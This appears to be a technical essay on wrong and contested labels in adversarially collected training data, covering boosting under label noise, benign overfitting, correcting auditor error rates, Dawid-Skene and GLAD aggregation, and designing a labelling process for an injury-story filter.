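Boosting algorithms from the 1990s show the effects of this kind of weighting. AdaBoost, the best known, trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their votes. After each round, it raises the weight of the inputs that the latest classifier got wrong, so that they make up half of the total weight.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inputs have wrong labels. The first classifier disagrees with the labels on those 10 and on 40 hard inputs, so these 50 inputs then hold half of the total weight, and the 10 with wrong labels hold 10%. If the second classifier classifies every input correctly, it disagrees only with the 10 wrong labels, and those inputs then hold half of the total weight. Another classifier that was correct on every input would have a weighted error of 50%, the same as guessing. To do better, the third classifier has to reproduce some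 of the wrong labels.

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, tested AdaBoost on nine datasets after randomly changing a share of the labels. He compared it with a single decision tree and with bagging, which also combines many trees but trains each on a random draw from the data, without giving extra weight to examples that earlier trees got wrong. Each cell in the table gives the numbers of datasets on which the first method was clearly better, clearly worse, or neither.

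| Labels changed | AdaBoost against one tree | Bagging against one tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 | 5–0–4 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 | 1–5–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 | 1–6–2 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 | 0–6–3 |

AdaBoost was the best method on clean labels but fell behind bagging when 5% of the labels were changed. Dietterich chose these datasets because the methods had already differed on them, and his statistical test tends to give too many false positives, but the reversal is too consistent for either to explain it.

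Researchers then designed boosting algorithms that increase the weights of misclassified inputs less sharply, but Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that this can't solve the problem in general. Their result covers algorithms that minimise a convex penalty. AdaBoost's penalty is e^(−*z*), where *z* is the strength of the combined vote for the recorded label, and is negative when the vote goes against it. Any such penalty keeps growing as the vote against the recorded label gets stronger. For every such penalty and every rate of random label errors below 50%, they construct a set of four inputs that the algorithm classifies perfectly when trained on clean labels, but half of which it misclassifies when trained on noisy labels.

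Each of the four inputs is a pair of numbers, and the correct answer is always "yes". The algorithm gives a weight to each number and answers "yes" if the weighted sum is positive. For AdaBoost with 10% of labels flipped, the inputs could be (1, 0), (0.05, 0.25) and two copies of (0.05, −0.05). Putting all the weight on the first number classifies every input correctly. But (1, 0) then gets a very confident "yes", which AdaBoost penalizes heavily whenever the label has been flipped, so it limits the first weight to about 1.27. It raises the second weight to about 2.01, because this reduces the penalty on (0.05, 0.25) more than it increases the penalty on the two copies of (0.05, −0.05). Those copies then score about −0.04, so AdaBoost answers "no" to both, although 90% of their labels are "yes".

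Long and Servedio prove that neither stopping the algorithm early nor capping the total weight avoids such failures. But they constructed their datasets to make boosting fail, so the theorem doesn't predict how badly it would do on a typical dataset. They also point out that some boosting algorithms with a different design tolerate random errors. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failures to the restriction to weighted sums rather than to the convex penalty. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, a non-convex algorithm, coped with random errors.

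### What happens when a network memorises wrong labels

A large neural network is flexible enough to memorise many wrong labels and still do well on ordinary test data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that this memorisation makes the network vulnerable to small alterations of the input. If a network has memorised a wrong label on one image, an attacker can take a similar image that the network classifies correctly and alter it slightly towards the mislabelled one until the network's answer changes.

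Their theorem assumes the model fits every training label, the errors are random, and most of the data fall into a fairly small number of tight clusters, each containing only one class. With enough training data, every cluster is then likely to contain a wrong label. For example, suppose the data form 100 equally common clusters and 1% of labels are wrong. By their formula, about 76,000 training inputs are enough for a 95% chance that every cluster contains at least one error. An attacker who can move an input across its cluster could then change the model's answer on any input, even if the model makes almost no mistakes on unaltered inputs.

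In experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving random labels to a growing share of the training images raised the error rate on altered images much faster than the error rate on ordinary ones. In a simpler task built from two digits, the altered images that fooled the network lay close to mislabelled training images of the other class. The network learned the correct labels first, and fewer attacks succeeded before it had fitted the wrong ones, so stopping training early helped.

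Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a version that doesn't need the clusters and holds for essentially any data. The number of examples it requires depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the region where the data lie. For MNIST, it requires more than 10^784 images, whereas the effect already appears with about 50,000. They also show that no theorem can do much better without further assumptions, because on some data a classifier can fit each wrong label in a tiny isolated spot and remain robust almost everywhere else. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend partly on how they fit wrong labels, which the theorem doesn't describe. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also proves that fitting noise can make a model extremely vulnerable even when the true function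 is robust.

Human labelling errors seem to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10, using labels chosen by a vote of three annotators. About 9% of these labels were wrong. The network trained on them was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, and clearly more robust than one trained with the same number of random errors. They suggest that people mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. Consistent with this, the mislabelled images scored higher on a measure of how much an image differs from the rest of the data.

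This is less reassuring for adversarial data. A writer who finds a gap in a definition is likely to submit many similar inputs, so one doubtful judgement can put wrong labels on a whole cluster. The robustness tests also started from ordinary test images, while an attacker can start from an unusual one. But these theorems all assume that the model fits its training labels completely, and some models don't. For example, Redwood Research's injury classifier never properly learned the contractors' rewrites.

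### Labels on altered images

For image classifiers, adversarial training usually means training on images that have been altered slightly to raise the model's loss but keep their original labels. This might stop the model from memorising wrong labels, since it has to give the same answer for all slightly altered versions of an image. Sanyal and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all of the labels, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random.

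The labels that the adversarially trained network failed to fit were mostly wrong, but it still fitted most of the wrong labels. About 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images had random labels, and roughly 8,100 of those were wrong, since one random digit in ten is right by chance. The network fitted about seven in eight of these wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues also found that such networks fail on some unusual images with correct labels, and then on similar test images. A method that resists wrong labels can therefore also fail to learn the rare cases that adversarial data are meant to supply.

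Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that the alterations themselves create wrong labels. If an altered picture of a cat looks slightly less like a cat, its label should be less certain, but the picture keeps its original label. They suggest that this explains robust overfitting, in which accuracy on altered test images starts to fall partway through adversarial training. Their proof assumes that the original labels are correct and that the model's probabilities approximate the true ones.

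Several of their experiments fit this explanation. Ordinary training on a fixed set of adversarially altered images also produced overfitting, while training on images with random noise did not. Overfitting disappeared when the alterations were small. They also replaced each label with a mixture of the original label and the probabilities predicted by an earlier adversarially trained model. With these mixed labels, accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images fell only from 49.1% at its best to 48.8% at the end of training, compared with a fall from 47.4% to 41.4% with the original labels.

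But Dong and colleagues use "label noise" to mean more than label error. If 90% of people would still call the altered picture a cat, the label "cat" counts as 10% noise, although a careful reviewer would keep it. Their evidence comes from models, not from people who labelled the altered images. The alterations changed each pixel by at most 8 levels. People in experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues rarely misclassified photographs altered by up to 16 levels, though those photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10's images. Softer labels may also reduce overfitting for reasons unrelated to what people would see.

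### Overconfidence from adversarial data alone

Adversarial data can also teach a model to ignore real disagreement. Li and Michael trained the language model RoBERTa for natural language inference on three mixes of data:

- about 943,000 ordinary pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI
- about 163,000 pairs from *Adversarial NLI*
- all of these together

The test compared each model's probabilities with the actual split of opinion on about 3,100 ordinary pairs, each with 100 human votes.

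The three models were about equally accurate, both on pairs where people agreed and on pairs where they didn't. But the model trained only on adversarial data was far more confident, and its probabilities were further from the human votes, especially on pairs where people disagreed. Its answers with a probability above 80% were also less reliable than the other models' answers at the same confidence, clearly on SNLI and marginally on MultiNLI. The model trained on all the data had none of these problems.

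Li and Michael suspect that verification removed the contested pairs. This can be only part of the explanation, because most of the training pairs were never verified. Writers may also have preferred clear-cut sentences that were sure to earn the bonus. Test pairs from unfamiliar sources could also have made the model overconfident, but Li and Michael consider this less likely, since unfamiliar text should have lowered accuracy too.

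Mixing in ordinary data is an easy remedy, since most developers do it anyway. But the ordinary pairs outnumbered the adversarial ones by almost six to one, and the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough. Repeating the adversarial pairs five times would have given the two sets nearly equal weight.

### Whether adversarial data helps despite its errors

If wrong labels did serious harm, training on adversarial data should sometimes produce a worse model than training on the same amount of ordinary data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found that it often did. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages either normally or to fool a model. Workers in the adversarial groups earned an extra 15 cents for each question the model got wrong. Other workers checked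 about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded everything from writers who failed too many checks.

Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained adversarial questions that had fooled the model, the second contained a random sample of all the adversarial questions, and the third contained questions from the workers who wrote normally. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answer exactly matched the reference after training on each set, in the case where writers tried to fool BERT.

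| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (numerical reasoning, also adversarial) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests and usually hurt elsewhere. The first two columns are the most relevant comparison for label quality because the same workers wrote both sets of questions under the same instructions. Selecting the questions that had fooled BERT led to worse results on four of these five tests, as would be expected if the selection raised the share of wrong labels.

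But Kaushik and colleagues didn't measure how many answers were wrong in each set, and the sets differed in other ways. For example, fewer of the questions that fooled BERT were about dates and people, so a model trained on them would have seen fewer examples of common question types. As in Li and Michael's experiment, adding the original training data reduced the disadvantage.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, thought that a single round of collection was too short to show the benefit. They ran 20 rounds of data collection for natural language inference on ten passages, gathering 550 new sentences per round with each of three methods. Some workers wrote without a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and some tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Experts wrote the test sentences about the same passages,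 without trying to fool a model.

For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary sentences gave the best results. By round 20, training on the sentences written against the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy, compared with about 79% for ordinary ones, which is 26% fewer errors. This may be partly because the adversarial sentences were more varied and their wording gave away the answer less often. Each cost about twice as much as an ordinary sentence, but the ordinary data had stopped producing much improvement. The advantage was limited to the ten passages, as all three methods performed about equally well on two outside tests.

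Wallace and colleagues also checked labels much more strictly than Kaushik and colleagues. At least three people labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's label. A sentence was kept only if all three agreed, or if four out of five agreed after two more votes. This check and a spam filter removed 37% of the sentences written against the retrained model and 30% of the ordinary ones. The result is good evidence that adversarial data can help once people have checked it, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the discarded sentences had been left in. Neither team trained models on the same adversarial inputs with and without corrected labels, which would distinguish the harm done by wrong labels from the effect of unusual inputs.

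## Measuring and combining labels on hard inputs

To correct the labels on adversarial inputs, a developer needs to know how often the people rechecking them are right. Their record on easier inputs can be a poor guide. For example, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, had the same experienced pathologists look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue samples from Portugal and Mozambique, and compared the results with a DNA test. The pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese patients (96%) but only 63 of 95 infected Mozambican patients (66%), probably because the Mozambican infections were fainter. Among the infections that both methods detected, 21% had a low density of bacteria in Mozambique, compared with 5% in Portugal.

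Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe how a test's performance varies between groups of people. Selecting the inputs that a model gets wrong also changes the mix of cases, so an annotator who catches 96% of the label errors in an ordinary batch may catch a much smaller share in a selected one. Annotators can also do better on selected inputs, as they did on AdVQA's questions. The developer therefore has to measure accuracy on the selected inputs.

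### Controls from the selected inputs

Annotators are usually checked with controls, which are inputs whose answers are already known. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that controls should resemble the other inputs and have answers that are certain. For a task comparing two chatbot answers, they chose as controls the comparisons whose outcome a reward model predicted with the most confidence. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these controls separated careful annotators from careless ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

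Controls of this kind catch people who aren't paying attention. They can't measure how accurate an attentive person is on hard inputs, because they are drawn from the easiest comparisons.

Routine maintenance can make controls easier still. *SemStyle* (2018), which had people rate image captions, started with clear examples, then revised or removed the controls that workers kept failing and added questions on which all three annotators had agreed. Revising or removing a control makes sense if workers fail it because its recorded answer is wrong. But this practice also removes any control that fools most people, so annotators will look accurate on the remaining ones however badly they do on deceptive inputs.

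The safest controls are a random sample of the selected inputs whose answers experts have established slowly and carefully. The developer can then return these inputs to the ordinary queue. The sample should include both correct and incorrect labels, because if every label were incorrect, an annotator could get a perfect score by rejecting them all. It should also keep the inputs that the experts found difficult.

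Annotators must not recognise the controls. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can work together to identify them and then take more care over them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) says this is easier when a small set of controls keeps reappearing. It also cites a rule of thumb that the number of controls should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 20 controls for 400 labels. That rule comes from tasks such as guessing prices, where controls help decide how much weight to give each worker's guess. Twenty controls are far too few to measure an error rate precisely.

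### How anyone can know the answer

A hard control needs an answer that somebody knows but that annotators struggle to find. One solution is to construct the input. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, used computer-drawn creatures called Greebles, which are male if their horns point up and female if they point down. The pictures were only 48 pixels wide, so annotators had to look closely, but the answers were certain. A developer could similarly insert a bug into a correct program. Making an injury in a story less explicit is riskier, because the result may be a contested input, as happened with some of the contractors' rewrites.

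Another solution is to use information or time that the annotators don't have, such as a DNA test, a program's full set of tests or a much longer reading time. These have to settle the same question that the annotators answer. They may not do so for ImageNet-Hard's staged photographs, where an annotator who rejects the label of an unrecognisable object has not clearly made a mistake.

Agreement between careful reviewers is weaker evidence of the right label. Guo chose 30 controls from ImageNet photographs on which both relabellings agreed, excluding the 14% on which they disagreed. Contested inputs can't serve as controls, so controls measure accuracy only on inputs that have a right answer.

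### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

Suppose an auditor rechecks a set of labels and flags the ones that seem wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong labels that the auditor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct labels that the auditor flags. The flagged labels come from both groups:

flagged share = detection rate × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share of wrong labels gives

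true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced this correction in epidemiology to estimate how common a disease is.

Guo used it to correct the volunteer's figure of 41% wrong labels in the half of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet. On the controls, the volunteer flagged none of the 15 correct labels and 10 of the 14 wrong ones, a detection rate of 71%. The corrected share of wrong labels is therefore 0.41 / 0.71, or about 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 90%.

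Most of that width comes from having only 14 known errors. The table shows how the interval would narrow with more known errors if the volunteer still caught 71% of them and the 41% figure were exact.

| Known errors among the controls | Interval for the detection rate | Interval for the corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 45–88% | 46–90% |
| 50 | 58–82% | 50–71% |
| 100 | 62–79% | 52–66% |
| 400 | 67–76% | 54–61% |

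The 41% is itself an estimate from 143 images, with an interval of 33% to 48%. Even if the detection rate were known perfectly, the corrected share would still range from about 46% to 67%. Beyond about 40 known errors, the small number of audited images adds more uncertainty than the detection rate does.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. There were no false alarms among the 15 correctly labeled controls, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 18%. A rate of 10% would lower the corrected share from 57% to 50%. Guo's interval probably leaves out this uncertainty, because resampling controls that contain no false alarms never produces one.

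Which controls to add depends on how common wrong labels are. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows that errors in the detection rate matter most when the true share is high, and errors in the false alarm rate when it is low. If only 1% of labels are wrong and the auditor catches 71% of them, a false alarm rate of just 2% raises the flagged share to 2.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with about ten controls of each kind, then dividing the rest according to which kind contributes more uncertainty.

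### Borrowed error rates

The 57% estimate also depends on the assumption that the volunteer judged sketches and staged photographs as accurately as the ImageNet photographs used as controls. If the volunteer missed half of the wrong labels on the audited images, the true share would be 82%. If they missed a tenth, it would be 46%.

Such an assumption can fail badly. The pathologists found the bacterium in 64% of the Mozambican patients. Correcting this figure with their detection rate for Portuguese patients, and ignoring false alarms, gives 66%, but the DNA test detected the bacterium in 93%.

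Guo tested borrowed error rates on images whose labels people had already rechecked. Two AI judges flagged 17% of the labels, but 32% were actually wrong. The correction gave 32% when it used the judges' error rates on random ImageNet images, but only 6% when it used their rates on images that eight classifiers had all misclassified. The judges had wrongly flagged about 14% of the correct labels on those misclassified images, so the formula attributed most of the 17% to false alarms. Controls chosen by repeating ImageNet-Hard's own screen also gave too low an estimate, 14%. Controls that are merely hard, or that come from a similar screen, may therefore be no better than random ones.

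The correction is also unreliable when the auditor is barely better than chance, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied AI judges that graded two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's acceptance rate was 0.38 higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it graded one model, but only 0.09 higher when it graded the other. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In one comparison, reusing a judge's error rates across models made the better model appear worse with high confidence.

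A low flagged share is reassuring only if the detection rate is known. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that found only about a fifth of the defect patterns in AI agents that carry out transactions. If it also caught a fifth of defective individual replies and raised no false alarms, a flagged share of 10% would mean that half the replies were defective.

### What a majority vote adds

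Developers often ask several people and take the majority answer. If three annotators answer a yes/no question independently, and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

| Each annotator's accuracy | Majority of three | Majority of nine | Unanimous panels of three that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 23% |
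| 40% | 35% | 27% | 77% |

Voting improves accuracy a lot when annotators are usually right and a little when they are slightly better than chance, but reduces it when an input misleads most of them. On inputs where each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a larger panel is more likely than a smaller one to choose the wrong answer, and when three annotators all agree, they are wrong about three times out of four.

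Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose annotators are always right on five sixths of the inputs but only 40% accurate on the deceptive remainder. Their average accuracy is 90%. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 97% of the time, but it is right only 89% of the time because their mistakes fall on the same inputs. Only 4% of unanimous answers are wrong across the whole pool, but 77% are wrong if an adversarial search picks out the deceptive sixth.

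Annotators can also make the same mistakes because they had the same training, read the same misleading guideline or talked to one another. If all three annotators on a panel always give the same answer, the panel is exactly as accurate as one of them.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives everyone equal weight. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, instead estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, without needing known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the error rates:

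1. Start with provisional answers, such as the share of votes for each label on each input.
2. Treat these as the truth, and calculate how common each true label is and how often each annotator gives each label to inputs of each kind.
3. Treat those rates as the truth, and recalculate the probability of each answer for every input. Multiply how common the answer is by each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave, then rescale the results to add up to 1.
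4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose half of a set of stories contain an injury. Three annotators each notice half of the injuries and wrongly report an injury in 2% of the harmless stories. If only one annotator reports an injury, the majority answer is "harmless". But the model compares 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for an injury with 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.019 for a harmless story, and gives an injury a probability of 87%. This is sensible because these annotators miss injuries much more often than they report false ones.

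*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the correct answers and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. Two of the twelve annotators were adversarial, which also favoured Dawid-Skene because it can learn which annotators are unreliable. In another version without those two, where errors didn't depend on the true answer, Dawid-Skene's advantage was only 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

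The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a case with three AI annotators, two of which share mistakes. Assuming independence leads to the wrong choice there, even with the correct error rate for each annotator. Suppose, more simply, that two annotators are each 80% accurate but always give the same answer, and a third is 90% accurate. If the pair answers "yes" and the third "no", treating all three as independent gives "yes" a probability of 64%. Counting the pair as one vote, since the second answer adds no information, gives 31%.

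Deceptive inputs cause a worse problem. In a yes/no task, it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether annotators are right 60% of the time or wrong 60% of the time, because swapping the two answers throughout fits the data equally well. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the solution in which most annotators are right. If most of them are wrong, the model will converge on the wrong answers and give its lowest accuracy estimates to the annotators who answered correctly.

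Mixing in ordinary inputs doesn't solve this, because the model assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same on every input. If three annotators are 95% accurate over a mixed pool, the model assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to any answer they all give, including on the deceptive inputs.

### GLAD and the difficulty of an input

Whitehill and colleagues added difficulty to the calculation. In their model, GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), the probability that an annotator is right is

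1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the annotator's skill and β, which is always positive, is the input's easiness. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2, 73% when it is 0.5 and 55% when it is 0.1. As in Dawid-Skene, the calculation starts with a guess, computes the probability of each answer, adjusts the skill and easiness values to fit, and repeats.

In a simulation with easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper describes 25 good annotators for every bad one, but majority voting would then have made almost no errors, so the ratio was probably reversed. GLAD also did better with human annotators who judged whether smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. Its answers matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting,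 a difference of ten photographs.

GLAD can represent hard inputs but not deceptive ones. In the model, a skilled annotator's accuracy falls towards 50% as an input gets harder, but never below 50%. The model allows for annotators with negative skill, who tend to give the wrong answer on everything, but a deceptive input misleads people who do well on other inputs. If such annotators all give the same wrong answer, their agreement counts as evidence that the input was easy.

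Whitehill and colleagues note that a developer can fix the answers to some inputs at their known values so that the model estimates the other quantities better. In Dawid-Skene, enough of these controls from a deceptive group would show that annotators are usually wrong on that group. But reversing their votes would be safe only if nearly every input in the group misled people in the same way, and a selected group usually also contains clear inputs.

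### Automated detection of wrong labels

Developers can also use a trained model to look for wrong labels. The simplest detectors flag an input when the model gives the input's recorded label a low probability. These detectors stop working once the model has memorised the wrong labels.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10N, which pairs CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. By the end of training, the classifiers reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels, so checking whether a prediction differed from the label found almost none of them.

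Their own detector calculates how strongly training on an input would change each of a chosen set of the network's parameters, scales these amounts to add up to 1, and compares the resulting pattern with the average for every class. It then gives the input the label of the closest other class and repeats the comparison. If the pattern fits better with the new label, the detector flags the old one. A picture of a cat labeled "dog" should fit better as a cat, even if the network has learned to answer "dog".

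Li and colleagues report how often a detector gives a random wrong label a more suspicious score than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, their method scored 94% to 96%, compared with 73% to 76% for three measures that shrink as a model fits its labels, including the loss. Their method averaged about 95% across all 22 tests, many of which used randomly changed labels, but scored only 86% to 91% on human labels for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. People often confuse similar categories, and these errors look more like correct labels, which may explain the weaker result.

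The detector still missed many errors, flagging 61% to 72% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10N and only 31% to 45% on CIFAR-100. Between 94% and 98% of its flags were right, but about 40% of the labels in these datasets were wrong. If its best detection and false alarm rates on CIFAR-10N stayed the same in a dataset with 1% wrong labels, only about a third of its flags would be right.

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, found a similar weakness in confident learning, a popular method that uses a model's predicted probabilities to find suspicious labels. On medical images, it raised few false alarms but missed many errors. Their alternative models how the network's internal features, taken from just before the final prediction, vary within each class. It flags an image whose features are much more typical of the other class. This method caught more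 errors, and its flags were no less reliable.

All of these detectors look for inputs that, to the model, resemble another class. Correctly labelled hard inputs can do the same, so deleting all flagged inputs from an adversarial set could remove many of the failures the developer was looking for. It is safer to have people recheck the flagged labels, along with a random sample of the unflagged ones, because the model may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes and the detectors could miss them.

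## Designing a labelling process for the hardest inputs

A developer building a filter to block any story in which somebody gets hurt should decide what counts as an injury, and what earns an attacker a bonus, before attackers start writing. Suppose an attacker submits a story that ends, "Maria came round on the kitchen floor with a taste of metal in her mouth." The filter puts the chance of an injury at 2% and lets the story through, so the attacker claims a failure. Maria has fainted, which may or may not count as an injury, and the metallic taste could be blood from a bitten tongue.

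### The definition and the attacker's bonus

A usable definition of injury should cover the questions that an attacker is likely to raise, such as whether fainting counts, how strongly a sentence has to imply an injury, and what annotators should answer when they can't tell. The developer won't foresee every question, so each label should include the version number of the definition the annotator used. If a later version adds a rule about fainting, the developer can find the older labels that need rechecking. The cut-off can also be wider for training than for testing, as the injury researchers came to prefer.

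Attackers will look for whatever earns the bonus fastest. Suppose that in an hour an attacker can write either ten borderline stories or two clear ones. Each annotator has a 50% chance of seeing an injury in a borderline story and a 95% chance in a clear one. The table shows how many bonuses the attacker can expect.

| Rule for the bonus | Ten borderline stories | Two clear stories |
|---|---|---|
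| Two of three annotators see an injury | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| All five annotators see an injury | 0.3 | 1.5 |

An hour of borderline stories pays more than twice as much as an hour of clear ones under the looser rule, but only a fifth as much under the stricter rule. Paying more for worse injuries would also push attackers toward clear stories. But requiring a unanimous vote also denies the bonus to an attacker who finds a real failure that most annotators overlook. The developer can let attackers explain such a case and appeal to an expert, with a small penalty for lost appeals.

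A deployed filter will also receive borderline stories, so it needs some in training, but attackers are a poor source of them. In the injury project, Ziegler and colleagues let contractors submit a handwritten example only if the classifier gave it less than a 5% chance of being an injury and the contractor believed it was one. Almost all borderline examples collected this way are therefore ones that somebody wanted to call injuries. A model trained on them may learn to treat their style as a sign of injury without learning where the boundary lies.

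The developer could instead commission borderline stories separately, in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, Maria might wake with a taste of metal in one version and toothpaste in the other. The developer would pay writers the same for each pair, however the filter classified the stories.

### First labels and where to spend more

Annotators should see Maria's story mixed in with ordinary ones, without the attacker's claim or the filter's score. One label per input is enough to start with. Suppose the developer has 10,000 inputs with one label each, and the filter's answer differs from the label on 500 of them. Adding five more labels to each of those 500 would require 2,500 labels, compared with 50,000 for adding five to every input.

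Suppose that 300 of the 500 are real failures, 120 have wrong labels and 80 are contested, and that annotators are right 95% of the time when there is a clear answer. The developer could save money by collecting two more labels for each input, then another three only where those two differ. This would take about 1,240 labels, compared with 2,500 if every input got five. But if annotators are evenly divided on the contested inputs, the first two labels would agree by chance on about 40 of the 80, and those inputs would look settled. With five labels for every input, all five would agree on only about five of the 80.

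Relabelling only the apparent failures can lower the measured failure rate but not raise it, because it misses failures where the filter matched a wrong label. The developer should therefore also recheck a random sample of the other 9,500 inputs. Collecting five more labels on each of 200 inputs would require another 1,000 labels. If two of the 200 turned out to be missed failures, the developer would estimate 95 among the 9,500, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 340. The upper end is higher than the number of real failures among the 500 apparent ones, so a developer who needs a more precise estimate has to sample more than 200 inputs.

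### Sending each disagreement to someone who can settle it

Suppose three of the five new annotators see an injury in Maria's story and two don't. The vote doesn't show what to do next, so each annotator should also give a one-sentence reason for their label.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) show in *TASTE* how much the reasons for disagreement can vary. They had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals from 1 to 5, then recorded pairs of them discussing their disagreements. A language model sorted the disagreements by cause. The last column of the table suggests a response to each cause.

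| Cause of the disagreement | Share | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Ask that person to read it again |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Supply the source or ask a specialist |
| The text confused both researchers | 6% | Rewrite or discard the item |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% | Add a rule to the definition |
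| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Run an experiment, if possible |
| They weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently | 21% | Keep the spread of opinion |
| Other | 19% | Decide case by case |

Only about a quarter of these disagreements came from a misreading or a missing fact, which a second look or a specialist could fix. The share would probably be higher for injuries, because judging them depends less on taste than judging research proposals does.

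In Maria's case, one of the two annotators who saw no injury missed the metallic taste and changes their answer on a second reading. The other argues that fainting isn't an injury and that the taste could be a symptom of illness. This disagreement goes to an adjudicator, who reads the explanations and checks whether the definition settles the question. The adjudicator needs to be able to answer "contested", because having to pick a side would make contested inputs look settled.

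The developer should keep the original votes, since agreement measured after adjudication means little. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI systems acting in the physical world respond to risks, reports the agreement between two experts' independent scores, before they resolved their differences. The final labels on one part of the benchmark were 144 passes and 156 failures, and this near-even split barely distorts kappa there.

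### Five ways to treat a contested input

If the definition doesn't settle Maria's story, the developer has five options.

| Treatment | Cost | A case where it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | May lose a real failure and leave the model overconfident | A test question whose answer depends on an unrecorded date |
| Relabel it | More labels or expert time | A long passage that annotators had skimmed |
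| Keep the spread of votes as a soft label | Several votes per input, and no single right answer to score against | A joke that some groups of people find hateful and others don't |
| Treat it as unsafe | The filter blocks more harmless inputs | A story generator that can simply write another sentence |
| Revise the definition | Rechecking earlier labels | A question that many inputs raise |

A soft label uses the share of votes for each answer as the training target. If 60% of annotators see an injury, the loss is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the filter's probability of an injury. This loss is lowest when *q* is 0.6, whereas training on the majority label would push *q* towards 1. Five votes give a rough estimate of the share for a single input, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. These errors partly average out over a large training set, but they make it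 hard to tell whether a single story is contested.

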